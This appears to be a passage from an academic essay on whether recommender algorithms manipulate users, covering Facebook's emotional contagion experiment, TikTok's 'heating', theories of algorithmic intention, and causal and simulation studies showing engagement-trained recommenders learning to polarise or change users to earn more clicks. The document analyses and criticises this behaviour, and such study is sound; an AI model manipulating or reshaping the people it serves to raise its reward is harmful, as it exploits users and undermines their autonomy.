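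Klenk also objects to the principle. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a more expensive model by getting the buyer to imagine how impressed his colleagues will be. If the buyer sees through this, the salesman has not manipulated him on the covert account, even though he would have said the same things with the same intentions to a more gullible customer. Klenk thinks that whether someone manipulates should depend on what the manipulator does, not on whether the target notices. He also fears that the covert account would encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining the companies.

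This objection is weaker than his examples. Many words for wrongs apply only when the act succeeds. A man who tells a lie that nobody believes has not deceived anyone, but we can still blame him for trying. Susser and colleagues similarly recommend judging "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A regulator could forbid these whether or not a particular user saw through them. But this doesn't answer the examples of Zaire and Marianne, because influencing them doesn't require hiding anything from them. Klenk defines manipulation by the manipulator's indifference to whether the influence shows people their reasons, so his definition allows manipulation to be open.

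Other philosophers keep the idea of concealment but apply it to the manipulator's intentions. Radim Belohrad (2019) holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from the real ones. This account fits Iago well, who speaks to Othello as a loyal friend while planning to ruin him. Othello knows that Iago is influencing him but doesn't know why, so he doesn't resist as he otherwise might. The account also fits Klenk's politician, who campaigns for the environment without caring about it.

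The view that manipulation is hidden influence doesn't account for nagging. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a teenager who nags for a new phone makes her aim obvious, and so do adolescents who press a friend to smoke. Gregory Whitfield (2020) proposes a weaker condition, that the manipulator uses methods that obscure his intentions and allow him to deny them. But the teenager couldn't plausibly deny what she wants, and her nagging would work no better if she could.

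Whitfield's condition is more useful for platforms than for families. A company that quietly promotes a video can always say that the software predicted people would like it, and no viewer can tell from the video whether this is true. Under Belohrad's condition, a service that openly says it wants people to spend more time on it would not count as manipulative, whatever methods it used to get them to do so.

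### Harmless influence that goes unnoticed

The covert account also has the opposite problem, since people fail to notice a lot of influence that nobody would call manipulation. In Klenk's example, a patient may pay no attention to what a nurse does during an operation, but she isn't manipulating him. Susser and colleagues compare digital technology to a pair of glasses, which the wearer looks through and forgets about. They conclude that such technology is already hidden "in a real sense", and so an ideal instrument for manipulators. But glasses affect nearly everything their wearer does without being manipulative, so an influence isn't manipulation just because people forget about it.

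Requiring the influencer to intend the concealment deals with the cases of the nurse and the glasses, but not obviously with that of a spam filter. The company that runs the filter deliberately keeps its rules secret so that spammers can't get round them, and the filter affects which messages people read and answer. If intentional concealment were enough for manipulation, every good spam filter would manipulate its users. The fuller definition avoids this result, because the filter doesn't exploit any weakness in how users decide. Most people also assume that a filter has secret rules, so finding out about them wouldn't go against their expectations. Recommenders use similar secret rules against fake accounts, which is a good reason not to count everything a platform conceals as a step towards manipulation.

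Susser and colleagues are less clear about whether it is manipulative to give people true information for an undisclosed purpose. Minnesota once sent residents a letter saying that 90 per cent of them paid their taxes, hoping that the other 10 per cent would follow. Susser and colleagues call this plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state presented the figure. But most people who receive such a letter from a tax office could probably guess its purpose.

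### Facebook's missing posts and TikTok's promoted videos

In January 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week without telling them. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock described the experiment in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014). They wanted to know whether people pick up emotions just by reading one another's posts. Their software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. For one group of users, the feed left out some positive posts. Each positive post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance, depending on the user, of being left out when the feed loaded. Another group lost negative posts in the same way, and control groups lost a comparable share of posts at random. The missing posts stayed on the friends' own pages.

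The researchers then counted the emotional words in what these users wrote. The table shows the difference from the control groups in emotional words as a share of all words, in percentage points.

| Posts that Facebook reduced | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative posts | +0.06 | −0.07 |

People who saw fewer positive posts used roughly one fewer positive word per thousand. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what psychologists conventionally call small, and the researchers could detect them only because the groups were so large. The word counts are also weak evidence about mood, because someone whose friends seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact.

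The public argument was mostly about consent. The three researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. Forbes then reported that Facebook had added research to that policy only in May 2012, four months after the experiment. Cornell University's review board had decided that its ethics rules did not apply, because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal, PNAS, later said in an expression of concern that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules on human subjects, but that the experiment might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

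One defence is that Facebook's ranking already left out posts every day, so the experiment changed only which ones. But a user who knew about the ranking would have assumed that it was based on predictions of what she wanted to see. The experiment made that assumption false, and she had no practical way of finding out. Ware, who framed concealment in terms of the opportunity to consent, would have reason to object even if the data policy had mentioned research from the start, because users cannot learn about a particular intervention from a general clause.

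The influence was therefore covert and intentional. It is less clear whether it exploited a vulnerability. Facebook assigned people at random instead of looking for those who were easily upset, and the researchers were measuring an effect, not trying to get users to make a particular decision. If concealment is enough for manipulation, Facebook manipulated the users whose choices about what to write were affected. On the fuller definition, the experiment is at most a borderline case, though it may still have been wrong to experiment on people who never agreed to it.

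TikTok's promotion of chosen videos fits the definition better. Emily Baker-White reported in Forbes in January 2023, under the headline *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral*, that staff at TikTok and its parent company ByteDance could push a video into For You feeds until it reached a certain number of views. Viewers saw no label on these "heated" videos, which made up 1 to 2 per cent of all daily views, according to an internal document. Her sources said the company had used heating to attract influencers and brands, and some employees had misused it to promote their own accounts or those of people close to them.

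TikTok replied that it promoted some videos to add variety and to introduce celebrities and new creators. It said that only a few people in the United States could approve promotions for American users, and that about 0.002 per cent of the videos in For You feeds were promoted. Both figures could be right, since one counts views and the other counts videos, but outsiders could not check either.

A TikTok user knows that something selects her videos, and she probably assumes that it is software predicting her taste. She probably also assumes that a video has three million views because people kept watching it. Heating makes both assumptions unreliable. By raising the view count, it also uses what Susser and colleagues call the bandwagon effect, our tendency to go along with what others seem to have chosen. Strudler's stricter condition probably holds as well, because heating would lose much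 of its value to an influencer if every heated video carried a label saying that TikTok had promoted it. Some of these promotions may have been harmless or even useful, such as a safety warning that the software had overlooked. That would be a reason to think the concealment was justified, though a label would usually have done no harm.

### Can a recommender choose covert means?

People at Facebook and TikTok decided to intervene, but it is less obvious what concealment means when a recommender learns how to get clicks without being told how. Tom Everitt, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues used the definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (2023), a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much technical discussion of AI safety. They argued that recommenders can meet this definition because training typically rewards them for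 influencing users by any means, including covert ones such as appeals to bias and emotion. They added that it was unclear whether current systems manipulate users.

In the comments, Chris Lakin doubted that "covert" was a coherent thing for a recommender to optimise against. Anything can appeal to the biases or emotions of the wrong person, he wrote, so any way of sorting covert from open influence would be subjective or depend on arbitrary social norms. Everitt replied that nobody trains a recommender either to prefer covert means or to avoid them, so it may use them if they are the easiest route to reward. Lakin answered that he wasn't sure using them was any different from not using them.

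Lakin proposed defining manipulation using Markov blankets. In probability theory, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one part of a system from the rest. Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. Lakin compares it to a bacterium's membrane. The bacterium can harmlessly let some things in through its channels, but it has no control over something that stabs through the membrane. Similarly, he suggests, the world normally reaches a person through their senses and their interpretation of what they sense. Irresistible manipulation is influence that bypasses this boundary, and he calls this bypassing "infiltration".

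He borrows a formula from the researcher Andrew Critch. Let V be the person's inner state, A their actions, P their perceptions and E their environment. Infiltration at time t is the mutual information

I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ),

which the full definition aggregates over time. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Here it is zero if, once we know what the person is now thinking, doing and perceiving, the state of the world around them doesn't help us to predict what they will think and do next.

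Everitt had asked whether all information would penetrate the blanket, since whatever we take in changes the brain. After Lakin's explanation, he granted the definition might work but questioned how much it added. Someone would have to define the membrane so that covert information got past it and other information did not, even though both arrive through the eyes and ears.

Ana's feed shows why this is hard. If her perceptions are the boundary, the jibe and the explainer on rent law both pass through it, so infiltration is zero for both. Nothing she reads on a screen could then count as manipulation, though an electrode in her brain might. Lakin could move the boundary further in, so that information also has to pass through her deliberation. He would then need to say which ways of responding to a post count as deliberation, a question philosophers were already debating before the diagram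 was introduced.

Everitt also said that by "covert" he roughly meant influence that bypasses rational deliberation. Susser and colleagues, by contrast, say explicitly that the issue for them is awareness, not rationality. If Ana replies in a temper but knows that the jibe provoked her, the influence is covert in Everitt's sense but not in theirs. Their sense is also a partial answer to Lakin's worry about social norms. Whether an influence is hidden does depend on what people in a given setting normally expect, but those expectations aren't arbitrary, and researchers can study them.

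### Asking users what they noticed

Carroll and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the obvious method of studying hidden influence, which is to ask users whether they were aware of what a system was doing. Users may be wrong about how the system works, and a confident wrong answer looks like awareness on a questionnaire. The researchers may not know the right answer either, because even the designers of a complex model don't fully understand its behaviour. Asking can also create the awareness that researchers are trying to measure, because people tend to agree with what an interviewer suggests. Some users who had never thought about whether a feed changed their behaviour will say yes when asked.

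Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how well people understand the system instead, for example by testing whether they can predict what it will do. Someone who understands a recommender well is harder to influence covertly. But this proxy can mislead in both directions. Hardly anyone could predict a spam filter's decisions, yet it manipulates nobody. Susser and colleagues observe that even people who know a technology well seldom think about how it works while using it. Ana might correctly predict in a test that X would rank the jibe first, and still not think about the ranking when she replies that evening.

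A questionnaire about what users noticed also leaves out half of the definition, which is whether they could easily have found out if they had tried. To test that, researchers would have to give people a reason to look and see what they found. In January 2012, the most determined Facebook user could have compared her feed with her friends' pages and found that some cheerful posts were missing, but she would have had no way to tell whether an experiment or the ordinary ranking had removed them.

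## Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Most definitions so far assume someone who means to influence the target. Noggle's manipulator tries to lead people astray, and Susser and colleagues require the manipulator to hide the influence on purpose. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes an invented case that doesn't fit this assumption. An engineer at Instagram builds a model to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. It measures interest in a video by how long people watch and interest in an advertisement by how often they click. After some training, it shows Americans of every political persuasion far-right videos calling for insurrection, together with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise with the videos and others find them repulsive but can't look away, so both groups keep watching and clicking.

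An engineer might build a recommender model expecting it only to find out what people already like, but the model might then pick videos that frighten viewers into buying guns. If a person had picked the videos for that purpose, almost everyone would readily call it manipulation. One could say that nobody manipulated the viewers, that the model itself intended to manipulate them, that manipulation needs no intention, or that the wrong is something other than manipulation. These answers also differ over who is responsible.

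### The people behind the system

On the simplest view, only people manipulate, and an algorithm is their tool. This view fits OkCupid's false match scores and TikTok's promoted videos, because employees made those decisions. With the gun videos, it is hard to say whose intention would count.

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, first looks for a manipulative intention in the company behind the algorithm. Philosophers disagree about whether companies can have intentions, and most theories of group intention trace them back to individuals. We could instead credit a company with an intention whenever that helps to explain its conduct. But companies control their public statements carefully, and these are often too general to reveal an intention. Nys and Engelen (2022) found evidence of a manipulative intention in Google's advice that app developers should consider several ways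 of making money. Graff replies that the advice does not specify what kind of influence developers should use to make money.

Individual employees are no easier to accuse of manipulation, because an organisation can cause harm that none of its members could have foreseen, even if the organisation as a whole could have. If one team chose watch time as the target, another signed up gun sellers as advertisers, and a third trained the model, each could truthfully deny intending the result.

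Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, said that its designers had asked how to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, thinks the connection between even such an openly stated intention and the influence on any one user is tenuous. Someone can want to hold people's attention without wanting to show them gun videos.

If only people can manipulate, then nobody manipulated the first viewers, though the company may have been careless. Suppose the staff learn from a report in March what the model is doing, and they leave it running because revenue is up. They are then using it knowingly, so the claim that they don't intend its effects is much less convincing. But on this view, a company can avoid the charge of manipulation by never checking what its model does.

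### Intention without a mind

Some computer scientists define intention by how a system works, so that they can ask whether it intended something without deciding whether it has a mind. Carroll and colleagues summarise several proposals. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, roughly, an agent intends an action if three conditions hold:

- it performed the action;
- it could have done something else;
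- by its own model of the world and its own goals, it expected the action to be at least as good as any alternative.

A recommender that always shows the video with the highest predicted watch time meets these conditions. It showed the gun video when it could have shown others, and it gave that video the highest score. But a route planner that picks the fastest road also meets them. In this rough form, the conditions establish that the model intended to show the video, but not that it intended to affect the viewer.

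Ashton borrows from criminal law to define when a system intends a result. The system must have alternative actions, be able to observe whether the result occurs, foresee that its action will cause the result, and benefit from the result. This definition is more useful because we can ask about each result separately. We could do this for the Instagram model, supposing that it predicts how long a viewer will watch the next video and that training rewards it for watch time and clicks.

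| Possible result | Can the system observe it? | Does it foresee it? | Does it benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The viewer watches to the end | Yes, it records watch time | Arguably, since it predicts watch time | Yes |
| The viewer becomes afraid of an insurrection | Not directly | Nothing in its design predicts fear | Only if fear keeps her watching |
| The viewer wants more such videos next month | Partly, from what she watches then | Only if it predicts that far ahead | Only if training counts next month's viewing |

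By this test, the model probably intends to keep the viewer watching but does not intend to frighten them, even though the fear is much of what makes the case look like manipulation. But the table describes only what the engineers built, and a large model might have learned an internal stand-in for fear that nobody has labelled. Carroll and colleagues point out that both sets of conditions are hard to check without access to the system's goals and its model of the world, which are often only implicit in the software.

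Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Carroll and colleagues suggest using Kenton's procedure to look for intent. If a system keeps adapting in ways that preserve or increase its influence on a person, its behaviour looks like the result of planning.

If viewers began to close the app whenever a gun video appeared, a recommender that keeps learning from new data would soon stop showing those videos. An ordinary thermostat would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to blow cold air. But a recommender that had finished its training might also keep showing gun videos until engineers retrained it. In that case, the system that adapts is the model together with the company's routine for updating it, which involves people.

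Graff thinks that critics of social media shouldn't base their case on anything as disputed as the intentions of algorithms. Carroll and colleagues avoid part of this objection, since their notion of intent doesn't require a mind. Finding intent in their sense could help a regulator show that the gun videos weren't a fluke, but it wouldn't shift any blame from the company to the model.

### Influence that exists because it works

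We could also define manipulation without intention, as any influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making. In a counterexample from Cardiff University, Daniel has been sober for three months since leaving a partner with whom he drank heavily. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has bypassed his reason, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

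*Manipulative Machines* (Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, 2022) deals with such cases by adding a condition. A behaviour or feature counts as manipulation only if it is there partly because it tends to influence people in this way. Daniel's reaction doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way. But the model shows gun videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to.

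This separates the two cases without mentioning anyone's intentions, but it can be hard to apply. Graff objects that it is often impossible to explain why a deep neural network produced a particular output. A clear report on a flood and a video that frightens people may both appear in a feed because they increase watch time. To tell them apart, we would need to know how long viewers would have watched if they had thought about it, which watch time doesn't measure.

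On this view, the algorithm is the manipulator, but the company has to take precautions before releasing it. Similarly, a dog's owner is responsible when the dog bites a visitor.

### Klenk's indifference view

Klenk asks what the manipulator fails to care about. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he proposes that M aims to manipulate S if and only if:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something through some method; and
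- M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons S may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator would have used the method even if it had shown the target no reasons at all. Caring whether the target has reasons isn't enough to avoid manipulation. Parents who distract a toddler to get her into a coat know that she has a good reason to wear it, but they don't use the distraction to show her that reason. Klenk counts such parents as manipulative, though he suspects that what they do is often permissible.

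Marcia Baron's work on manipulativeness is a forerunner of this view. Baron (2003) treats manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, one of two extremes with a virtue between them. A manipulative person steers others too much, in the wrong way or towards the wrong ends, while someone with the opposite vice, isolationism, influences others too little. Werner quotes her describing manipulativeness as a kind of arrogance, in which a person supposes that other people's decisions are hers to make. According to Carroll and colleagues, Baron doesn't require manipulators to be aware that they intend to manipulate, only that they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they do so.

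Klenk defines manipulation entirely by this recklessness about means. He first called it carelessness but changed the word to "indifference", because manipulators often plan very carefully. Iago, for example, plots carefully against Othello but doesn't care whether Othello sees what there is really reason to believe.

The definition still refers to someone's aims, so it doesn't yet cover a system that has none. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaces aims with functions. Some websites make it very hard to cancel a subscription because this keeps customers from leaving, which can be true even if no single designer intended it. YouTube's "watch next" algorithm similarly functions to keep people watching, and how it does so is largely unconstrained. If it offers someone an extremist video, it does so because the video is likely to hold her attention, not because it will show her any reason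 to watch it. On this account, a recommender that optimises for engagement can manipulate people whatever its designers intended, and the gun videos are a clear case.

A viewer may care less about how to classify the system than about what happened to her. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* therefore defines manipulated behaviour separately, as behaviour explained by an injustice. Othello would have had the same complaint if Iago had been a robot. His suspicion of his wife would have been just as tragic if it had come from a bad dream, but it would not have been the product of manipulation.

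This would let us describe what happened to the viewer without settling what kind of thing the algorithm is, but only if we can say what injustice she suffered. In several of Klenk's examples, including Othello's, the injustice is the manipulative act itself. To say the same about the gun videos, we would first have to show that the system acted manipulatively, which is what we were trying to avoid.

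### Explanations chosen for their effect

Companies often answer complaints about their algorithms by explaining how the algorithms work. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that such explanations can themselves be manipulative. He was responding to Hao Wang's work on FICO, the credit score that most American lenders use. Wang argued that telling people what raises their score, such as paying bills on time, leads them to accept its standards as natural and stop asking whether the system is fair. Wang called this manipulation because it exploits a vulnerability.

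Klenk agrees that transparency can manipulate people but rejects this reason. He argues that following norms is an ordinary human trait, not obviously a weakness, and that an unfair credit system would be no better if it were secret. For him, whether the company manipulates people depends on why it chose its particular way of explaining. If it explains its algorithm in a short video because people understand videos better than text, it isn't manipulating them, but it is if it chose video to win favour with users and researchers, even if every statement in the video is true.

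Graff describes a panel on Facebook that shows users why they are seeing an advertisement. When the advertisement was for bath bombs, the panel listed the user's interactions with pages about haircare and with advertisements for personal care. On Klenk's account, the panel is manipulative if Facebook's staff chose these details to make the targeting look harmless, but not if they chose them to help the user judge the advertisement, even though she would see the same panel in either case.

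Klenk accepts this consequence. An honest attempt to inform people isn't manipulative if it fails, while an attempt to impress them is manipulative even if it happens to inform them. But a clear explanation written for publicity may help a user more than a muddled one written in good faith. Klenk can reply that the effects on users still matter when we judge how bad the manipulation is. That is reasonable, but then knowing that an explanation is manipulative does little to help users decide whether they can rely on it.

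### Indifference everywhere

Almost any software optimised to change behaviour seems to meet Klenk's definition. A clinic might test reminders at different hours and then send them at whatever time brings in the most patients. The clinic doesn't choose that time to show patients why they need a check-up, so the timing is manipulative by Klenk's definition. Klenk acknowledges that very many sales would count as well, but replies that calling an influence manipulative doesn't imply that it is wrong overall.

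The reply is consistent, but if the clinic's reminders and the gun videos are both manipulative, calling the gun videos manipulative no longer explains what is wrong with them. We need a further account of when indifference is objectionable, and that account would provide most of the moral explanation. In 2024 Klenk himself described the danger of classifying too many AI systems as manipulative as a key challenge for his view.

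He had earlier suggested that machines may be unable to influence people in any other way. He wrote that most of them could not understand causes, let alone what it means for one thing to be a reason for another. That premise is less secure now that language models can discuss the reasons for a recommendation. Some rankings also would not need such understanding. Engineers could build a system to favour items that help people decide, and this purpose would explain what it shows, just as the purpose of a good textbook explains the order of its chapters.

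Another objection is that an algorithm seems no more indifferent than a thermostat. We blame people for indifference because they could have cared, and neither an algorithm nor a thermostat can care. Klenk's functional version partly answers this, because a recommender trained for engagement has the function of influencing people, while a thermostat has the function of regulating a room's temperature. But if a shop sets its thermostat to whatever temperature keeps customers inside longest, the thermostat helps to influence people, and it still seems strange to accuse it of indifference, since only the shopkeeper could have cared. Similarly, it seems better to direct Klenk's charge at the people who chose engagement as the target when they could have chosen something else, even if they meant no harm.

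If manipulation depends on motives, we have to know why people chose a particular way of influencing others. Werner raises this problem for Noggle's 1996 account, which judges manipulation by the influencer's own ideals. He argues that if manipulation depends entirely on the influencer's mind, other people can hardly ever tell whether it has happened, and so cannot reliably blame or excuse anyone for it. Klenk's account has the same weakness where it relies on motives, since outsiders rarely know why a company chose a particular notification. Klenk admits that it is unclear whose motives count in a large organisation. He tentatively suggests that the wish to reveal reasons should be strong enough to shape the choice in a range of circumstances, though it need not be the only or main motive. A company could show this by keeping the clearer of two designs even when it brings in fewer clicks.

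Werner also objects that Noggle's account gives too little guidance even to people who sincerely want to avoid manipulating others. On this account, they should consider, by their own standards, what is ideal for the other person. A designer who simply imagines herself in the user's place may miss what the user needs, but if she adopts all the user's values, she is no longer applying her own standards.

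Klenk's view handles some of Werner's examples better than others. Egon, who thinks other people's ideal state is whatever suits him, is plainly manipulative, because he doesn't care whether he shows them their reasons. But Werner also imagines a racist school principal who speaks to a student with elaborate contempt so that she will fear him. The principal may believe that his superiority is a good reason for her fear and that his manner reveals this reason. If a sincere but failed attempt to reveal reasons isn't manipulative, Klenk has to say that the principal isn't manipulating her. A designer with a badly mistaken idea of what gives users a reason to keep scrolling could use the same defense.

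### Putting autonomy at risk

Graff thinks we can criticise platforms without settling any of this. In his example, Alice opens a fictional social network called Sharely one evening and sees photo after photo of her friends at parties. She grows dissatisfied with her own quiet evenings. Then an advertisement appears for a concert by a band she only vaguely likes, and she buys two tickets. Sharely's algorithm had learned that people like her tend to click on such advertisements after seeing photos like these, especially in the evening.

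Graff proposes that online influence is wrong if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it, though other considerations may outweigh this. He compares it to negligence. If a badly maintained building collapses on its tenants, the housing company has wronged them whatever it intended. He takes no position on whether to call such online influence manipulation.

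He sets out two conditions for autonomy, each of which people can meet to some degree. One is the capacity to act for good reasons. Someone who goes to a dentist for pain treatment, not knowing that the dentist bribed his way through dental school, wrongly believes she has a good reason to go. False news can mislead people in a similar way, and an advertisement that targets an irrational fear can get them to act against reasons they accept. The algorithm's training doesn't prevent this, because it rewards clicks whether or not people had a good reason to click.

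The other condition is that a person's decisions fit her broader commitments and plans. Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Spending one of them at a concert may be a good choice, and it does little harm to her autonomy. But if Sharely reaches her in the same insecure mood evening after evening, she may never get round to learning French, even though she had some reason for each choice. She may eventually stop thinking of herself as someone who cares about languages.

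This condition identifies something that an account based on deception or bad reasons would miss. But friends can also distract us from our plans. If Brandon invites Alice out every week, he predictably interrupts her French too, and he could stop. Graff can answer that Brandon doesn't track Alice's moods through her scrolling to time his invitations, and that he may hold back if he knows about her plans. An algorithm can detect passing moods from many small signs, and its training doesn't reward holding back. The difference is one of degree, so a regulator would have to decide how much risk is too much.

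Graff's view has a clear advantage in the case of the gun videos, because the company can be blamed even if nobody intended the result or can explain why the model chose a particular video. The company is to blame if it knew, or should have known, that a system trained only to hold attention was likely to exploit people's weaknesses, even if it didn't foresee gun videos specifically. Ignorance therefore protects a company much less than it would if manipulation required an intention to influence people.

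Graff compares exposure to social media with exposure to asbestos, where we can blame whoever exposed people to it without proving that it caused a particular person's cancer. But researchers have established that asbestos causes cancer. For Graff's argument to work, social media must also pose a real risk, which means people must generally be better at acting on their own reasons and plans when an algorithm isn't choosing what they see. He offers examples and plausible mechanisms, leaves a fuller review of the evidence to later work, and acknowledges that findings on social media and self-esteem are somewhat inconclusive.

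## How training for engagement can reward changing the user

How companies train recommenders is one reason to expect them to pose the kind of risk that worries Graff. A recommender rewarded for clicks can get more of them by learning what a user likes, or by showing her things that change her into someone who clicks more. Engineers usually intend only the first, but the system earns the same reward either way.

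### The path from a post to a later click

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to find such incentives in a system's design. The method uses a causal influence diagram, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Decision nodes represent what the system chooses, utility nodes represent what it is rewarded for, and structure nodes represent the other relevant variables. An arrow into a decision node shows what the system knows when it chooses, and any other arrow shows that one thing affects another.

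In Everitt and colleagues' diagram of a recommender, one arrow runs from the posts the system shows to the user's opinions, and another runs from her opinions to her clicks, which are the reward. Since the system can affect its reward by changing her opinions, it may have what they call an instrumental control incentive over her opinions.

To define this exactly, let D be the posts the system shows, X the user's opinions and U her clicks. For some other selection of posts, d, let U_X(d) be the clicks that the posts in D would get if she had the opinions that d would have given her. The system has an instrumental control incentive over X if, for some d and under every optimal rule for choosing posts,

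E[U_X(d) | what the system knows] ≠ E[U | what the system knows].

In other words, the system can change her opinions, and changing them would alter the expected number of clicks even if the posts stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. The opinions she held before she opened the app don't qualify, because no later post can change what she believed then. Late-night videos might also ruin her sleep, but if her sleep had no effect on her clicks, the system would gain nothing by ruining it.

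The path shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is or whether the system would gain by making the user angrier or calmer. This conclusion also depends on the diagram being right about what affects what.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, extend the diagram over time. They imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she is interested in politics and the other because his friends are in the photographs. The system has identical records of them, but they will probably respond differently to an article on federal politics. A realistic diagram therefore needs a node for interests that the system can't observe. Since reading can change those interests, a path runs from today's recommendation through the user's interests to her later clicks and the system's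 later reward. The system can earn more reward through this path without explicitly modeling her interests, as long as it can learn which recommendations tend to precede more clicks.

### When it pays to change the user

Suppose a user clicks on each ordinary item with probability 0.5. The system could first show her three provocative items, each of which she clicks with probability 0.3. Seeing all three makes her more easily drawn in, so she then clicks on whatever she sees with probability 0.8. If the system shows her T items in total, showing only ordinary items yields 0.5T clicks on average, while changing her yields 0.9 + 0.8(T − 3).

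| Items shown (T) | Clicks if the system leaves her alone | Clicks if the system changes her |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 22.5 |

The system loses 0.2 of a click on each provocative item, or 0.6 on all three. It gains an extra 0.3 on every later item, so two later items make up the loss. Changing the user therefore increases total clicks only when T is greater than 5.

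A system that maximises the next click compares a 0.5 chance of a click on an ordinary item with a 0.3 chance on a provocative one, and shows the ordinary item. It makes the same comparison every time, so it never gets the user to the state where she clicks with probability 0.8. A system that plans 30 items ahead compares 15 expected clicks from ordinary items with 22.5 from starting with provocative ones, and starts with the provocative ones. The two systems differ only in their planning horizon, which is how far ahead they count clicks.

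Engineers often set the horizon with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A click one step later is weighted by γ, a click two steps later by γ², and so on. If γ is 0, only the next click counts. In an endless feed, changing this user increases the weighted total of clicks if 0.3 + 0.5γ³ is greater than 0.5, that is, when γ is above about 0.74.

The example assumes that the provocative items always work and that nobody leaves. Over 30 items, showing the three provocative ones would still increase total engagement if they worked on only one user in ten, because the loss is small and the gain continues for the rest of the feed. But if more than about 35 per cent of users closed the app for good after seeing them, the system would get more engagement by not showing them to anyone. The incentive therefore depends on how people respond, which a diagram doesn't show.

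A system with a short horizon can still change its users. If the provocative items drew clicks with probability 0.6, the next-click system would show them to get those clicks and change the user as a side effect. This is closer to what happened with Ana's feed, which put the political jibe first because the system predicted it would draw replies that day.

Companies also have a good reason to train systems that plan further ahead. Suppose a user clicks on ordinary items with probability 0.5. A misleading headline raises that to 0.7 but annoys her, so the probability drops to 0.3 for later items. Over ten items, starting with the headline yields an average of 3.4 clicks instead of 5, so a system that plans ahead avoids the headline, while one that maximizes only the next click shows it. Carroll and colleagues report that reducing clickbait was one of the reasons platforms first became interested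 in long-term training, and find it ironic that such training also allows slower and less visible manipulation.

The arithmetic doesn't show that the change is bad for the user. The three unpopular items could be difficult jazz records, and the user could come to love jazz. Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it didn't change what students believe. An incentive to change people is therefore not necessarily an incentive to manipulate them, but a reward based only on clicks doesn't favour the jazz over the provocation if both get the same number of clicks.

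### Polarising simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard learning method would discover this kind of strategy by itself. They used Q-learning, in which a system keeps an estimate, Q, of the total future reward it can expect from each action in each situation. After each recommendation, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward it has just received and the second term is its best estimate for the situation that follows. Over many rounds, this passes credit for later clicks back to the recommendations that led to them.

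The simulated recommender showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each user consisted of three click probabilities, one for each source. A "strong left" user, for example, started with 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the others. Whenever a partisan user saw an article from the opposing side, she became more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a maximum of 0.75. The recommender's only inputs were how many articles from each source it had shown the user and how many of those she had clicked on.

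With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist articles, and this revealed which side the users were on. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, although they seldom clicked on them. For the rest of the session it mostly showed left-wing articles to users who were now more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they already liked, since opposing articles had no effect on them. The same three phases appeared with users more extreme than any in its training.

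Kasirzadeh and Evans also wrote a crude alternative that chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever had done best. It earned about as many clicks as the polarising strategy. They find it worrying that training repeatedly led to that strategy when a much safer one was almost as good. But the comparison suggests that a company in this position could give up the polarising strategy without losing many clicks.

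The simulation has five kinds of user in training, none of whom gets bored, leaves early or changes her mind because of something outside the feed. Kasirzadeh and Evans say their polarising effect is a greatly simplified version of one found by Christopher Bail and colleagues, in which seeing opposing views can make people more partisan. The results show that Q-learning will find and use such an effect if it exists, but not how many real users would respond in this way.

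Kasirzadeh and Evans assessed possible remedies by argument, without testing them in the simulation. Everitt and colleagues had suggested rewarding the system for the clicks a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of the clicks she actually makes. The system would then get no reward for changing her. The prediction would have to ignore the influence of earlier posts, perhaps by estimating how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone.

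But people also change for their own reasons. If a user takes up politics because of an election, a system that relies on a model of her old preferences will keep hiding political articles from her. If engineers update the model from her recent clicks, the system is again rewarded for changing her. Other remedies for related problems require that the system's observations reveal nothing about the user's interests, but then it couldn't learn what to recommend. Carroll and others have proposed penalising the system for shifting preferences, which requires a way to tell which shifts it caused.

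### How selection can undo a short horizon

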